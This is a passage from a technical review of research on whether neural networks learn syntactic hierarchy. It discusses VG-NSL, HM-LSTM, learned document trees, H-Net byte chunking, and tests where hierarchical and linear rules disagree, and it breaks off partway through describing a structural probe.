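Averaged over five runs, VG-NSL's F1 was 50.4 without the bias, 53.3 with it, and 54.4 with both the bias and pretrained word vectors. Random trees scored 27.1, and left- and right-branching trees about 23. The reference trees came from a conventional parser, which agreed closely with hand-drawn trees on a sample of 50 captions. VG-NSL's self-F1, which measures agreement between runs, was between 87 and 90, against 60.3 for PRPN, the text-only model that came closest in F1. VG-NSL therefore passed both usual tests.

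One baseline in the same study already suggested a simpler explanation. It merged the neighbours with the highest average concreteness, using word ratings from an earlier study of images and text, and applied its own head-initial bias. It scored 52.9, only 0.4 points below VG-NSL with the bias. Without the bias it scored 33.2, so word concreteness alone was not enough.

Kojima, Averbuch-Elor and colleagues (2020), in *What is Learned in Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition*, tested how little information the parser needs. VG-NSL represents each word with 512 numbers. They reduced this to one number per word for the merging decisions, though training still used the full vectors to match phrases with pictures. In their best version, the score for merging a left piece with value *l* and a right piece with value *r* is

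(*l* + 20*r*) / 21

and the merged phrase takes the larger of the two values.

In an invented example, the words in "a white cat on the lawn" have the values 0, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.7. "White cat" gets the highest score, 0.87, so the parser merges it first. It then adds "a", merges "the lawn", adds "on" to "the lawn", and joins the two halves. The result, ((a (white cat)) (on (the lawn))), is a sensible analysis, even though the parser has no categories for adjectives or prepositions.

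This version scored an F1 of 57.5, compared with 54.9 for VG-NSL when Kojima and colleagues retrained it in the same setting. The score depended heavily on the weight of 20 on the right-hand piece, which they set by hand. With equal weights, the parser in the example would join "on" to "white cat". In the experiment, equal weights lowered F1 to 49.7 and the share of prepositional phrases recovered from 72.3% to 38.3%. A different one-number version, which learned the two weights and averaged the values of merged pieces, scored 55.5. One number per word was therefore enough to match the original, but the 2.6-point lead depended on the hand-set weight.

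In the version with learned weights, the number mostly tracked how concrete a noun is, and it correlated at 0.94 with VG-NSL's concreteness estimates. "Giraffe" and "elephant" were at the concrete end, and "traveller" and "chart" were near the other. Kojima and colleagues then replaced every noun in the test captions with the word that their model rated most concrete, so that "girl holding a picture" became "elephant holding an elephant". This should have lowered VG-NSL's F1 if it relied on finer distinctions between nouns, but its F1 rose from 54.6 to 60.2.

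The swap did not always help. In the basic setting, without the head-initial bias, the most concrete word was "herd", and VG-NSL's F1 fell from 51.0 to 47.6. When the researchers left out one of the five simplified models, which had disagreed with the rest, the chosen word became "cat" and F1 rose to 57.2. The swap also relied on part-of-speech labels to find the nouns, so it gave the parser information it had not learned for itself.

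VG-NSL learned from pictures which words tend to anchor a phrase, and many of its noun phrases are real constituents, but there is little evidence that it learned a grammar beyond that. In the setting where the original model scored 54.9, it recovered only 26.6% of verb phrases. Its high self-F1 would be expected if every run found the same cue. However, the cue doesn't fully explain VG-NSL's trees. In that setting, the trees of the one-number version with learned weights had an F1 of 85.6 with VG-NSL's trees, while two separately trained sets of VG-NSL models agreed at 92.8.

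### Words and phrases from characters

Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016) made a similar claim in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* about a model that reads one character at a time. The model, HM-LSTM, has three stacked LSTM layers, and each of the lower two has a boundary detector that outputs 1 where a segment ends and 0 elsewhere. When a layer detects a boundary, it passes a summary of the segment to the layer above and clears its own memory. Between boundaries, the layer above keeps its old state. They trained the model only to predict the next character and concluded that it can discover the hierarchical structure of a sequence.

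The evidence offered for the segments was a set of pictures showing where the boundaries fell in short passages. First-layer boundaries tended to fall at spaces or just after them, and one fell after "tele" in "telephone". The second layer produced longer pieces, such as "consumers may" and "want to move their telephones a". The latter ends in the middle of "a little closer", so it is not a constituent.

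On the Penn Treebank, HM-LSTM scored 1.24 bits per character, against 1.29 for an LSTM that the same researchers trained. Bits per character is the average number of bits needed to encode the next character, so lower is better. On Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text, HM-LSTM set a record of 1.29.

In *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM*, Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018) obtained the original code and retrained the model. On Text8 it scored 1.36, almost the same as their LSTM's 1.37. Settings missing from the original paper may explain why they fell short of its result. They came closer to the original result on the Penn Treebank, so they used that dataset to test changes to one part of the model at a time. The table gives the score and how often each layer marked a boundary.

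| Model | Bits per character | Boundaries per character, layer 1 | Boundaries per character, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM-LSTM | 1.27 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| HM-LSTM, gentler slope | 1.27 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| HM-LSTM, no input from the layer above | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| HM-LSTM, simpler output layer | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| HM version of a simple recurrent network | 1.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 1.32 | – | – |
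| LSTM, simpler output layer | 1.26 | – | – |

The output layer, which combines the states of the three layers to predict the next character, explains most of HM-LSTM's apparent advantage over the LSTM. In its original form, HM-LSTM beat the LSTM, which has no boundary detectors, by 0.05 bits. When both models had a simpler output layer, the gap shrank to 0.01 bits.

The segments also changed without affecting the score. To compute gradients, training replaces each yes-or-no boundary decision with a sloping line. Halving the line's slope left the score at 1.27 but more than doubled how often the second layer marked boundaries. The best-scoring HM-LSTM marked a first-layer boundary on 64% of characters, which is far too often for the segments to be words. In one passage that Chung and colleagues illustrated, the second layer updated 56 times in 270 characters, or about once every five characters,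 which is close to the length of a word.

Kádár and colleagues could not reproduce the published segmentations and found no relation between segmentation and performance. Their evidence is limited, because they judged the segments from examples and boundary counts and did not score them against real word boundaries. The network with simple recurrent units predicted worst, and its segments were useless, with no boundaries in one layer and a boundary at every character in the other. But it may have predicted worst because it lacked LSTM units, not because of its segments.

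VG-NSL's trees were traced to one measured cue, but HM-LSTM's segments were not. The published first-layer boundaries mostly follow the space character, which a detector can recognise without knowing any words. Chung and colleagues suggest that the model also uses surprise, for example after "tele", which can have many different endings. Without grouping words into phrases, a model can still place boundaries where the next character is hard to guess. The design can save computation, because the upper layers update less often. The pictures published in 2016 are good evidence that one trained model found many word boundaries, but weak evidence that finding words improved its predictions.

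### Document trees learned from classification

Trees can also describe how a document's sentences relate to each other, for instance when one sentence elaborates on another. In a document tree of this kind, each sentence except the root has a parent sentence. Liu and Lapata (2017), in *Learning Structured Text Representations*, trained a network to classify documents and to learn such trees along the way. It scores every possible link between two sentences and turns the scores into probabilities:

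*P*(link) = total weight of the trees that contain the link / total weight of all trees

The weight of a tree is the product of the exponentials of its link scores, including a score for its root. The matrix-tree theorem, a result from graph theory, lets the network compute the summed tree weights through a matrix inversion, without listing the trees. The resulting probabilities determine how much information passes between sentences. The network does the same for the words within each sentence. Liu and Lapata described the resulting structures as "both interpretable and meaningful".

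The network sorted Yelp reviews into five classes with 68.6% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the best earlier system. It predicted the votes of members of the US Congress from their speeches with 76.5% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for a network that used a discourse parser, a program trained to draw document trees. Adding document trees to the version with only sentence trees raised accuracy by 0.6 points on Yelp and 1.9 points on vote prediction.

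These scores came from a single training run. Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations*, ran each model four times on five tasks and tested versions without the trees at one or both levels. They also fixed a bug and changed the direction in which information flows through the tree, but the original code gave similar results. The five tasks were the Yelp and debate tasks, telling very good science journalism from typical articles (with and without a control for topic), and telling a news article from a copy with its sentences shuffled. The table gives average accuracy. A tree is "vacuous" if its root is one of the first two or last two sentences and every other sentence attaches directly to it.

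| Task | Trees at both levels | No document tree | No trees | Vacuous document trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 68.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 73% |
| Congressional debates | 77.8 | 81.4 | 77.3 | 38% |
| Writing quality | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 42% |
| Writing quality, topic controlled | 81.1 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 14% |
| Sentence order | 94.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 100% |

The gain from document trees disappeared on Yelp and became a loss of 3.6 points on the debates. Four runs of the original code on the debates had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, more than the 1.9-point gain Liu and Lapata reported from one run. Document trees helped only in the writing task with the topic control, by nearly two points. Even there, the original code averaged 79.6%, hardly better than with no document tree.

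A vacuous tree does little more than pick out one sentence, and that sentence often contains the answer. Reviewers tend to open or close with a verdict, and speakers in Congress tend to do the same with their position on the bill. Ferracane and colleagues show a debate speech whose root is the opening sentence, in which the speaker rises "in opposition to" the bill. To test this more widely, they measured which words appear more often in root sentences than elsewhere. In the Yelp reviews, these included "star", "rating" and "underwhelmed", and in the debates, "oppose" and "thank". In the writing-quality task, they included "silicon", "valley" and "venture", so the model may have been classifying articles by topic.

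The word lists show an association but don't prove that the root's words decided the answers, because nobody edited those sentences to see whether the classification changed. The network also uses link probabilities rather than the single best tree the researchers extracted, so a vacuous tree could hide weaker links that matter. However, the accuracy results don't depend on the extraction, and they show that the document trees were unnecessary on four of the five tasks.

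Ferracane and colleagues then tried to improve the trees on the one task where trees had helped. Removing the LSTM that carries information across sentences increased the average tree height from 4.0 levels to 11.5, but accuracy fell from 81.1% to 77.8%. Letting information pass up through four more levels of the tree raised accuracy to 81.7%, and the trees averaged 9.6 levels. The original and final models therefore classified about equally well with very different trees. Neither model's trees resembled those of a discourse parser, which averaged 25 levels and mostly linked sentences that were close together.

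The original claim holds up better for sentences than for documents. Ferracane and colleagues found that the trees within sentences improved accuracy on every task except writing quality, and Liu and Lapata had reported that 38.7% of the sentence-level links learned from entailment matched those of a conventional parser. The document trees, however, mostly served to find one informative sentence.

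### Learned cuts in a stream of bytes

Most language models read text as tokens, which are pieces of words from a list fixed before training. H-Net learns its own pieces from raw bytes, the units in which computers store text. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, describe a small encoder that reads every byte and compares each position with the one before:

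*p*<sub>t</sub> = ½ (1 − cos(*q*<sub>t</sub>, *k*<sub>t−1</sub>))

Here *q*<sub>t</sub> and *k*<sub>t−1</sub> are vectors computed from the encoder's states at the two positions, and cos measures how closely their directions match. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is at least 0.5, the model starts a new chunk. A large main network processes only one vector per chunk, and a small decoder turns its output back into predictions for individual bytes. The model is trained to predict the next byte, with an extra loss term that keeps the average chunk length near a target. The two-stage version groups the chunks into larger chunks. Hwang and colleagues say that such models discover abstractions from raw data.

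The H-Net paper also includes an unusually good control, a version of H-Net with the same architecture that uses a fixed rule to cut at spaces and similar bytes. The table gives bits per byte, where lower is better, and average accuracy on seven downstream tasks. Within each size, all the models use about the same amount of computation per byte.

| Model | Smaller size: bits per byte | Accuracy | Larger size: bits per byte | Accuracy |
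|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with tokens | 0.756 | 53.3 | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| H-Net, cuts at regular intervals | 0.780 | 51.6 | – | – |
| H-Net, cuts at spaces by rule | 0.755 | 53.4 | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| H-Net, one learned stage | 0.755 | 53.6 | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two learned stages | 0.743 | 55.5 | 0.715 | 58.2 |

The placement of the cuts matters, because cutting at regular intervals did worse than every other H-Net. But the one-stage model gained almost nothing over the space rule at the smaller size and was slightly worse at the larger one. Hwang and colleagues found that its learned boundaries fell mostly at spaces, which explains the similar results. They reasonably see this as a sign that word boundaries are natural units that a model can find from prediction alone, but a model can find them by detecting only the space byte.

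The evidence for more content-sensitive cuts comes mainly from the two-stage model, which outperformed the space rule by 2.1 points of accuracy at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. Its second stage sometimes joined words into one chunk, such as "the backbone" and "such as", and in text with the spaces removed it often still cut between words. The space rule could do neither. These examples show that the model responds to context, though a frequent pair like "such as" can form a chunk through frequency alone. The accuracy gain is harder to interpret, because a second stage might help whatever its chunks contain, and there was no two-stage model with fixed cuts to test this.

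On Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, the two-stage model scored 0.703 bits per byte, against 0.748 for the space rule and 0.740 for the transformer with tokens. On a Chinese test of pronoun reference, it scored 66.3%, against 62.9% and 59.9%. Learned cuts are useful when no simple mark is available, but the space rule is a weak control for Chinese. Its chunks averaged 3.4 bytes, barely more than one Chinese character, while those of the two-stage model averaged 5.8. To keep the computation equal, the space-rule model had a main network of 19 layers instead of 30, so its worse results may partly reflect its smaller network. On computer code, where spaces and line breaks are common, the two-stage and space-rule models tied at 0.316 bits per byte.

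Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, measured where the boundaries fall instead of judging them from examples. Their measure, boundary enrichment, is

*B* = average surprisal at chunk starts / average surprisal at all positions

The researchers trained their own H-Net on English, German, code and mathematics, and compared it with SOMBRERO, a variant that learns to start chunks where the next byte is hard to predict. *B* is the average surprisal of the next byte at chunk starts divided by the average over all positions, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that byte. If *B* is 1, the model starts chunks at positions that are, on average, no harder to predict than the rest.

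| Model | Bits per byte | Boundary enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts every five bytes | 0.889 | 1.00 |
| H-Net | 0.670 | 1.19 |
| H-Net with the extra training term for hard bytes | 0.664 | 2.77 |
| H-Net with smoothing applied to every byte | 0.657 | 2.61 |
| SOMBRERO | 0.657 | 3.04 |
| H-Net, scaled up | 0.613 | 2.00 |
| SOMBRERO, scaled up | 0.613 | 3.13 |

H-Net predicted far better than equal cuts, although their enrichment was similar. Enrichment and prediction improved together in some comparisons, most clearly when smoothing replaced H-Net's original way of handling uncertain boundaries. But the version with the extra training term had better enrichment than the version with smoothing and predicted worse. When Neitemeier and colleagues scaled H-Net and SOMBRERO up to about 2.2 billion parameters, the scores were the same despite very different boundaries. H-Net averaged 47.3% on their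 downstream tests, and SOMBRERO averaged 46.3%.

H-Net can divide text into words and still have a boundary enrichment near 1. In the examples that Neitemeier and colleagues show, their H-Net tends to start a chunk at the first letter of a word, while SOMBRERO tends to start it at the space before. In "the cat", a chunk that starts at the space lets the main network help predict "c", which is hard. A chunk that starts at "c" lets it help only with "a", which is easier. The two models divide text into nearly the same words, but the one-byte shift changes the measure considerably. Boundary enrichment therefore measures how well a model allocates its computation, not whether its chunks are linguistic units.

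SOMBRERO's chunk boundaries depend on content. In a string that repeats the digits 1 to 9, it starts few new chunks once the pattern is clear, then starts one where a digit is missing. This is a sophisticated use of context, but the boundaries track predictability, which falls at the start of a word as well as at a missing digit.

The designers of H-Net++, a later version of H-Net for Persian, link its better scores to boundaries that fall between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Neitemeier and colleagues describe H-Net++ as a sign that learned segmentation can pick up a particular language's spelling cues. Persian writing often marks morpheme boundaries with an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner, so a model could find many morphemes the way the one-stage H-Net finds English words. Crediting the scores to morphemes would require comparing H-Net++ with a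 network of the same design that cuts at those marks by rule, the same kind of control as in English.

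## Tests on sentences where hierarchical and linear rules disagree

Researchers found the simpler cues behind the caption parser and the document trees only after the models' designers had reported success. They can also choose a suspected cue in advance and build the data around it. They train a model on examples that fit both a linear rule, which depends only on word order, and a hierarchical rule, which depends on how the words group. Then they test the model on examples where the two rules give different answers.

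If the test examples are like the training ones, both rules get every one right. Accuracy on these examples therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the model has induced hierarchical structure. On the disambiguating examples, the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%. HANS applies a similar idea to entailment, but the models tested on it were trained on MultiNLI, which contains many other cues. In the studies below, a small grammar generates the sentences, so the researchers know that both rules fit the training examples.

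### Which auxiliary moves

To turn "The dog can swim" into a question, English moves the auxiliary, or helping verb, to the front, giving "Can the dog swim?" The sentence "The dog can chase the cat that does purr" has two auxiliaries, and the main one comes first, so moving the first auxiliary and moving the main one both give "Can the dog chase the cat that does purr?"

In "The dog that does bark can swim", the two rules disagree:

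- Moving the first auxiliary (linear) gives "Does the dog that bark can swim?"
- Moving the main auxiliary (hierarchical) gives "Can the dog that does bark swim?"

The hierarchical rule treats "the dog that does bark" as one constituent and moves the auxiliary that follows it. Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules but learn the hierarchical one anyway, so they must have an inborn bias towards it. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are.

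McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, built the dataset that most later studies use. In half of its 100,000 training examples, the model must turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it must copy the statement. Sentences with a relative clause after the subject, such as "that does bark", appear only in the copying examples, so the training data never shows one turned into a question. Researchers usually score only the first word of the question, because models often garble the rest and the first word is enough to tell the two rules apart.

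In a second task, tense reinflection, the model must put a past-tense sentence into the present. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims", which agrees with "zebra", and the linear rule gives "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". In the training examples, both rules give the same verb form.

### Recurrent networks with and without trees

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of several recurrent models. In each model, an encoder network processes the input sentence and a decoder network produces the output. Some models also have attention, which gives the decoder access to the encoder's states for individual input words. Content-based attention weights these states according to their contents, and location-based attention does not. The table gives median accuracy. The first column of scores measures whether the complete output is correct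 on familiar question-formation data, and the other two measure only whether the auxiliary or verb form is correct on disambiguating data.

| Network | Familiar data | Questions, disambiguating | Tense, disambiguating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, content attention | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| GRU, content attention | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| LSTM, content attention | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| GRU, location attention | 77 | 78 | 0 |
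| ON-LSTM | 93 | 5 | 5 |
| Tree-structured GRU, correct trees | 96 | 99 | 94 |
| Tree-structured GRU, right-branching trees | – | 5 | 7 |
| GRU, correct trees as brackets in the text | – | 35 | 0 |

The first three networks were perfect on familiar data but scored 64%, 17% and 1% on the disambiguating questions. Two of the networks without trees usually moved the main auxiliary, but neither followed the hierarchical rule on tense. McCoy and colleagues had added the tense task because a model could move the main auxiliary based on which short word sequences are common in the data. ON-LSTM followed the linear rule on both tasks, despite its Treebank score.

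Only the network that used correct trees for both reading and writing followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It also wrote 69% of the disambiguating questions correctly in full, while the other networks wrote almost none. The controls show that neither a tree-shaped computation nor the information in the trees was enough alone. When the tree network was trained on examples that clearly supported the linear rule, it moved the first auxiliary every time, so its hierarchical answers reflect a bias in how it learns rather than a limit on what it can compute.

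McCoy and colleagues concluded that one apparent transfer of the hierarchical rule between tasks was probably spurious. When they trained a GRU without attention on tense reinflection together with questions that clearly supported the hierarchical rule, its score on the disambiguating tense data rose from 4% to 99%. But this happened only after they added "do" or "does" to the tense sentences, which made them resemble the question data. The question data included sentences such as "my zebras by the yak do read", so the network could have learned the agreement pattern directly from them.

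### Transformers that switch rules late

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers did best on familiar data but strongly favoured the linear rule on sentences where the two rules disagree. The paper attributed transformers' success on other syntactic tests to their huge training sets rather than to any bias in their design.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that this conclusion depended on when training stopped. Earlier researchers had stopped once accuracy on familiar data no longer improved. When training was extended to 300,000 steps, average accuracy on the disambiguating data rose from under 40% to nearly 90% for questions, and from under 50% to nearly 80% for tense. Accuracy on familiar data had levelled off long before these gains, so it did not reflect them.

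Depth also affected generalisation. Murty and colleagues trained ten copies at each of five depths from 2 to 10 layers. Most copies of medium depth eventually passed 80% accuracy, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. The medium models were also the easiest to approximate with a tree-structured network. But the trees that best approximated each model became closer to the correct parses during training, even in models that never generalised hierarchically. A model's computation can therefore resemble the right tree without its answers following the hierarchical rule.

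The training objective also differed from the earlier studies, not just the length of training. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five runs each. Language modelling requires the model to predict every word of the statement and the question, while the other objectives score only part of the sequence, such as the question or the moved auxiliary. Nearly all the models reached about 100% on familiar data, but only language modelling led to high accuracy on disambiguating data in all five tasks, and it averaged only about 75% on English questions and on tense.

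Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler account when a model has to explain whole sentences. To test this, they wrote grammars by hand for a version of the agreement task and compared them with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*G* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *G*) × *P*(*G*)

*G* is a grammar and *D* is the training data. *P*(*G*) is higher for grammars with fewer categories and rules, and *P*(*D* | *G*) measures how well the grammar fits the data. The table gives logarithms, so a total closer to zero is better. A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as article, singular noun, verb.

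| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Any category can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits slightly better but needs many more rules, so the hierarchical grammar scores higher overall. With 12 types, the crudest grammar scores highest. Transformers trained on 120 types followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly, while those trained on 12 types showed no preference. Two datasets are a small sample, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed how strongly the calculation penalised complexity.

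A model can also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that scored 30% on the disambiguating questions early in training and searched for subnetworks by switching off some of its attention heads, the components that decide which earlier words each position draws on. They found one subnetwork that scored 100% on those questions and another that scored 0% but was still perfect on familiar data. The same search found neither in untrained networks. In the trained model, it still found both late in training, when the whole model mostly followed the hierarchical rule. When the training data included 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, the search found no subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

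### What the training sentences contain

The copying examples do not involve moving an auxiliary, but they strongly affect which rule a model learns for questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, changed only those examples and trained 50 copies of a transformer on each version. Every model scored 100% on familiar data. A centre-embedded clause sits between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog that does bark can swim". When no copied sentence had such a clause, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied sentences had one, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

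Qin and colleagues attribute this to what the model needs in order to predict the next word. If modifying clauses come only at the end of a sentence, a verb is close to its subject, so a model can match them by looking at nearby words. A centre-embedded clause separates the verb from its subject by a varying distance and has its own subject and verb, so tracking how the words are grouped becomes the more efficient method.

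Mixtures of the two kinds of sentence gave unstable results. To measure this, the researchers recorded accuracy on the disambiguating data every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

TV = (1/|*T*|) Σ<sub>t</sub> |Acc<sub>t</sub> − Acc<sub>t−1</sub>|

*T* is the set of checkpoints and Acc<sub>t</sub> is the accuracy at checkpoint *t*. Runs with a low TV ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy, while other runs swung back and forth throughout training, though their accuracy on familiar sentences did not show it.

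The variety of the training sentences mattered as well as their type. With fewer than five distinct tree shapes among the centre-embedded sentences, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule to shapes they had seen and failed on new ones. Between about 5 and 20 shapes, training was unstable, and with 50 or more the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. A model that has only memorised shapes from the training data could therefore score highly on a disambiguating test that reuses them.

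### Runs that split into two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained each question-formation model 80 times, changing only the random seed. When 10% of the copied sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, the average score on the disambiguating data jumped from near zero to about 80%. But few runs scored near the average, because they split into one group near 0% and another between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs still learned the linear one.

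The distribution of scores depended on model size. With 90% hierarchy-favouring sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. An average of 70% can therefore come from models that apply no rule consistently or from a mix of models that each apply one rule perfectly.

Reporting only the best run would hide this. If each run had a hypothetical 30% chance of learning the hierarchical rule, the chance that at least one of five runs learned it would be 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%.

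### Adding a stack

In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) looked for a design that follows the hierarchical rule without needing correct trees or very long training. They replaced one or two of a transformer's attention layers with a stack, which a parser can use to set an unfinished phrase aside while it deals with a clause inside it. In the simpler version, the network blends the results of adding an item, removing one and doing nothing. The "nondeterministic" version keeps a weighted record of every possible sequence of actions, so it doesn't have to settle on a single parse while reading.

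Each model had about 200,000 parameters and was trained until its predictions on familiar data stopped improving. The table shows the percentage of probability the models gave to each rule's answer on the disambiguating questions, averaged over five runs. All the models scored above 99% on familiar data.

| Model | First word, hierarchical | First word, linear | Whole question, hierarchical | Whole question, linear |
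|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 64.5 | 35.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| One simple stack layer | 32.5 | 67.5 | 3.9 | 20.2 |
| One nondeterministic layer | 73.2 | 26.8 | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| Two nondeterministic layers | 86.2 | 13.5 | 19.1 | 6.7 |

The plain transformer leans towards the hierarchical rule when judged by the first word, but towards the linear rule when judged by the whole question. On the whole question, about 88% of its probability goes to outputs that match neither rule. The nondeterministic stack made a real difference here, although the 31.8% had a standard deviation of 19 points across runs.

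The advantage did not extend to every task. On a version of tense reinflection, the model with one nondeterministic layer gave 41.6% to the hierarchical output and 52.1% to the linear one. This is much better than the plain transformer's 14.5% and 85.2%, but the model still favoured the linear rule. On German questions, the same model put the right verb first essentially every time but wrote the whole question correctly only 0.4% of the time. First-word accuracy measures which verb a model moved, so a high score doesn't show that the model can carry out the rest of the transformation.

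### Predicting the rule from attention

Researchers might be able to tell which rule a model has learned by looking inside it, even if they only have data like its training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers that judged strings of parentheses. In training, each string was either properly nested, like "(()())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like "(()", so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The strings used to distinguish the two rules, such as "())(", had equal numbers but were not properly nested.

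All the models reached at least 99% on familiar strings. On the disambiguating strings, 66 models scored exactly 0%, as the counting rule predicts, and about 10% of the models scored at least 90%. Another 18 scored about 55% because they followed an unanticipated rule, accepting a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of the incorrect ones. A model can therefore use different methods on familiar and new examples.

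Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, a sign of bad nesting. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head on familiar data scored above 50% on the disambiguating strings. These heads predicted hierarchical behaviour but did not always cause it. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, familiar accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the disambiguating strings often changed a lot. It fell in models whose heads consistently attended to the bad positions, but rose in models with another kind of nesting-sensitive head, whose focus depended on the last symbol, so heads of that kind had been working against the hierarchical rule.

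In question formation, the equivalent head attends to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of 79 transformers, 59 had such a head. The reported precision of 76% and recall of 85% imply that about 45 of those 59 generalised hierarchically, compared with about 8 of the 20 without the head. Disabling these heads left accuracy on familiar questions unchanged and changed accuracy on the disambiguating questions by less than one percentage point on average. The heads therefore modestly predicted hierarchical generalisation but had no clear causal role. Finding a cause requires intervening on the model's representations of syntax.

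### Known pieces in new combinations

A similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar rules appears in recent work on invented languages. Lake and Baroni had trained a network on many tiny languages, each with its own words and rules, so that it could infer a new language from a few examples. They presented its high accuracy as evidence that a standard network can combine known parts systematically. In an invented example, "blip" means RED, "gorp" means BLUE, and "zan" swaps the words on either side of it, so "blip zan gorp" means BLUE RED.

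In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained such a transformer, which scored 95.2% on the standard benchmark. But 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of three rule forms that had occurred together in training. Another 21 combined known forms in new ways, and only one contained a new form.

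They then changed the languages one property at a time. The transformer scored above 93% on single rules whose output repeats or reorders the arguments in two to eight pieces, including long rules that were rare in training. It scored 0% on rules that output only one argument, as if "blip zan gorp" meant only RED. These rules are simpler than the others, but no training language had one. The transformer could also answer each half of a two-rule chain correctly but fail on the two together.

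Accuracy fell as inputs grew longer, even within the training range, from 98.4% for two symbols to 64.5% for eight. With nine symbols, it was 16.3%. The network could still reproduce the example answers it had been given almost perfectly. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it succeeds by recombining familiar pieces and has not learned abstract rules.

### Why a pass is still behavioural evidence

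Passing a disambiguating test is much stronger evidence of hierarchical structure than an accuracy gain on a downstream task, because a model using the most obvious alternative rule would score zero. But the test rules out only the alternatives its designers built into it. For question formation, a model could learn to move the second auxiliary whenever "who" or "that" comes before the first one, and otherwise to move the first. This rule uses only word order. It gives the right answer for "The dog that does bark can swim" and would score 100% on the standard test, whose sentences have at most one relative clause on the subject. A perfect score therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between this rule and the hierarchical one.

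A sentence with one relative clause inside another distinguishes the hierarchical rule from the flat one. In "The dog that the cat that does purr can chase will swim", the main auxiliary is "will", but the flat rule moves the second auxiliary, "can", to the front and gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that the cat that does purr chase will swim?" A more elaborate flat rule might handle this sentence too. Each added level of nesting makes such rules longer and less plausible, and so does adding a second task such as tense reinflection, but no finite set of sentences rules them all out.

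The small grammars also limit the conclusion. The models learned from artificial sentences with about 75 different words, whereas language models trained on large text collections learn from far more varied evidence. According to figures that DuSell and Cotterell collected from earlier work, the pretrained model mT5 moved the correct verb in every disambiguating German question. But its pretraining text may have contained questions that settle which rule is right, so this result does not show that it would learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous evidence.

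Willkomm and colleagues rank benchmark scores as the weakest evidence that a model has learned rules, and controlled changes to the test, like those above, as stronger. Failing either can show that a model does not apply a rule systematically, but in their view passing both cannot show that it does. Showing that it does would require recovering an explicit grammar from the model's internal computations and checking that the grammar also predicts the model's answers, which they did not attempt.

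## Reading structure from internal states and changing it

Tests on sentences where hierarchical and linear rules give different answers measure a model's behaviour. Kulmizev and Nivre contrast these tests with probing, which examines a model's internal states, the vectors it computes for each word. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as a sentence's tree, from those vectors. If the probe succeeds, researchers can change the vectors and check whether the model's output changes as the tree predicts.

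### A probe for tree distance

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole syntax trees in the vectors of the language models ELMo and BERT. Their trees link single words instead of grouping them into constituents. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links from it, even though "the store was out of food" appears unbroken in the sentence.

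The probe is a matrix *B* that makes the following hold as nearly as possible:

*d*(*i*, *j*) ≈ ‖*B*(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>)‖²

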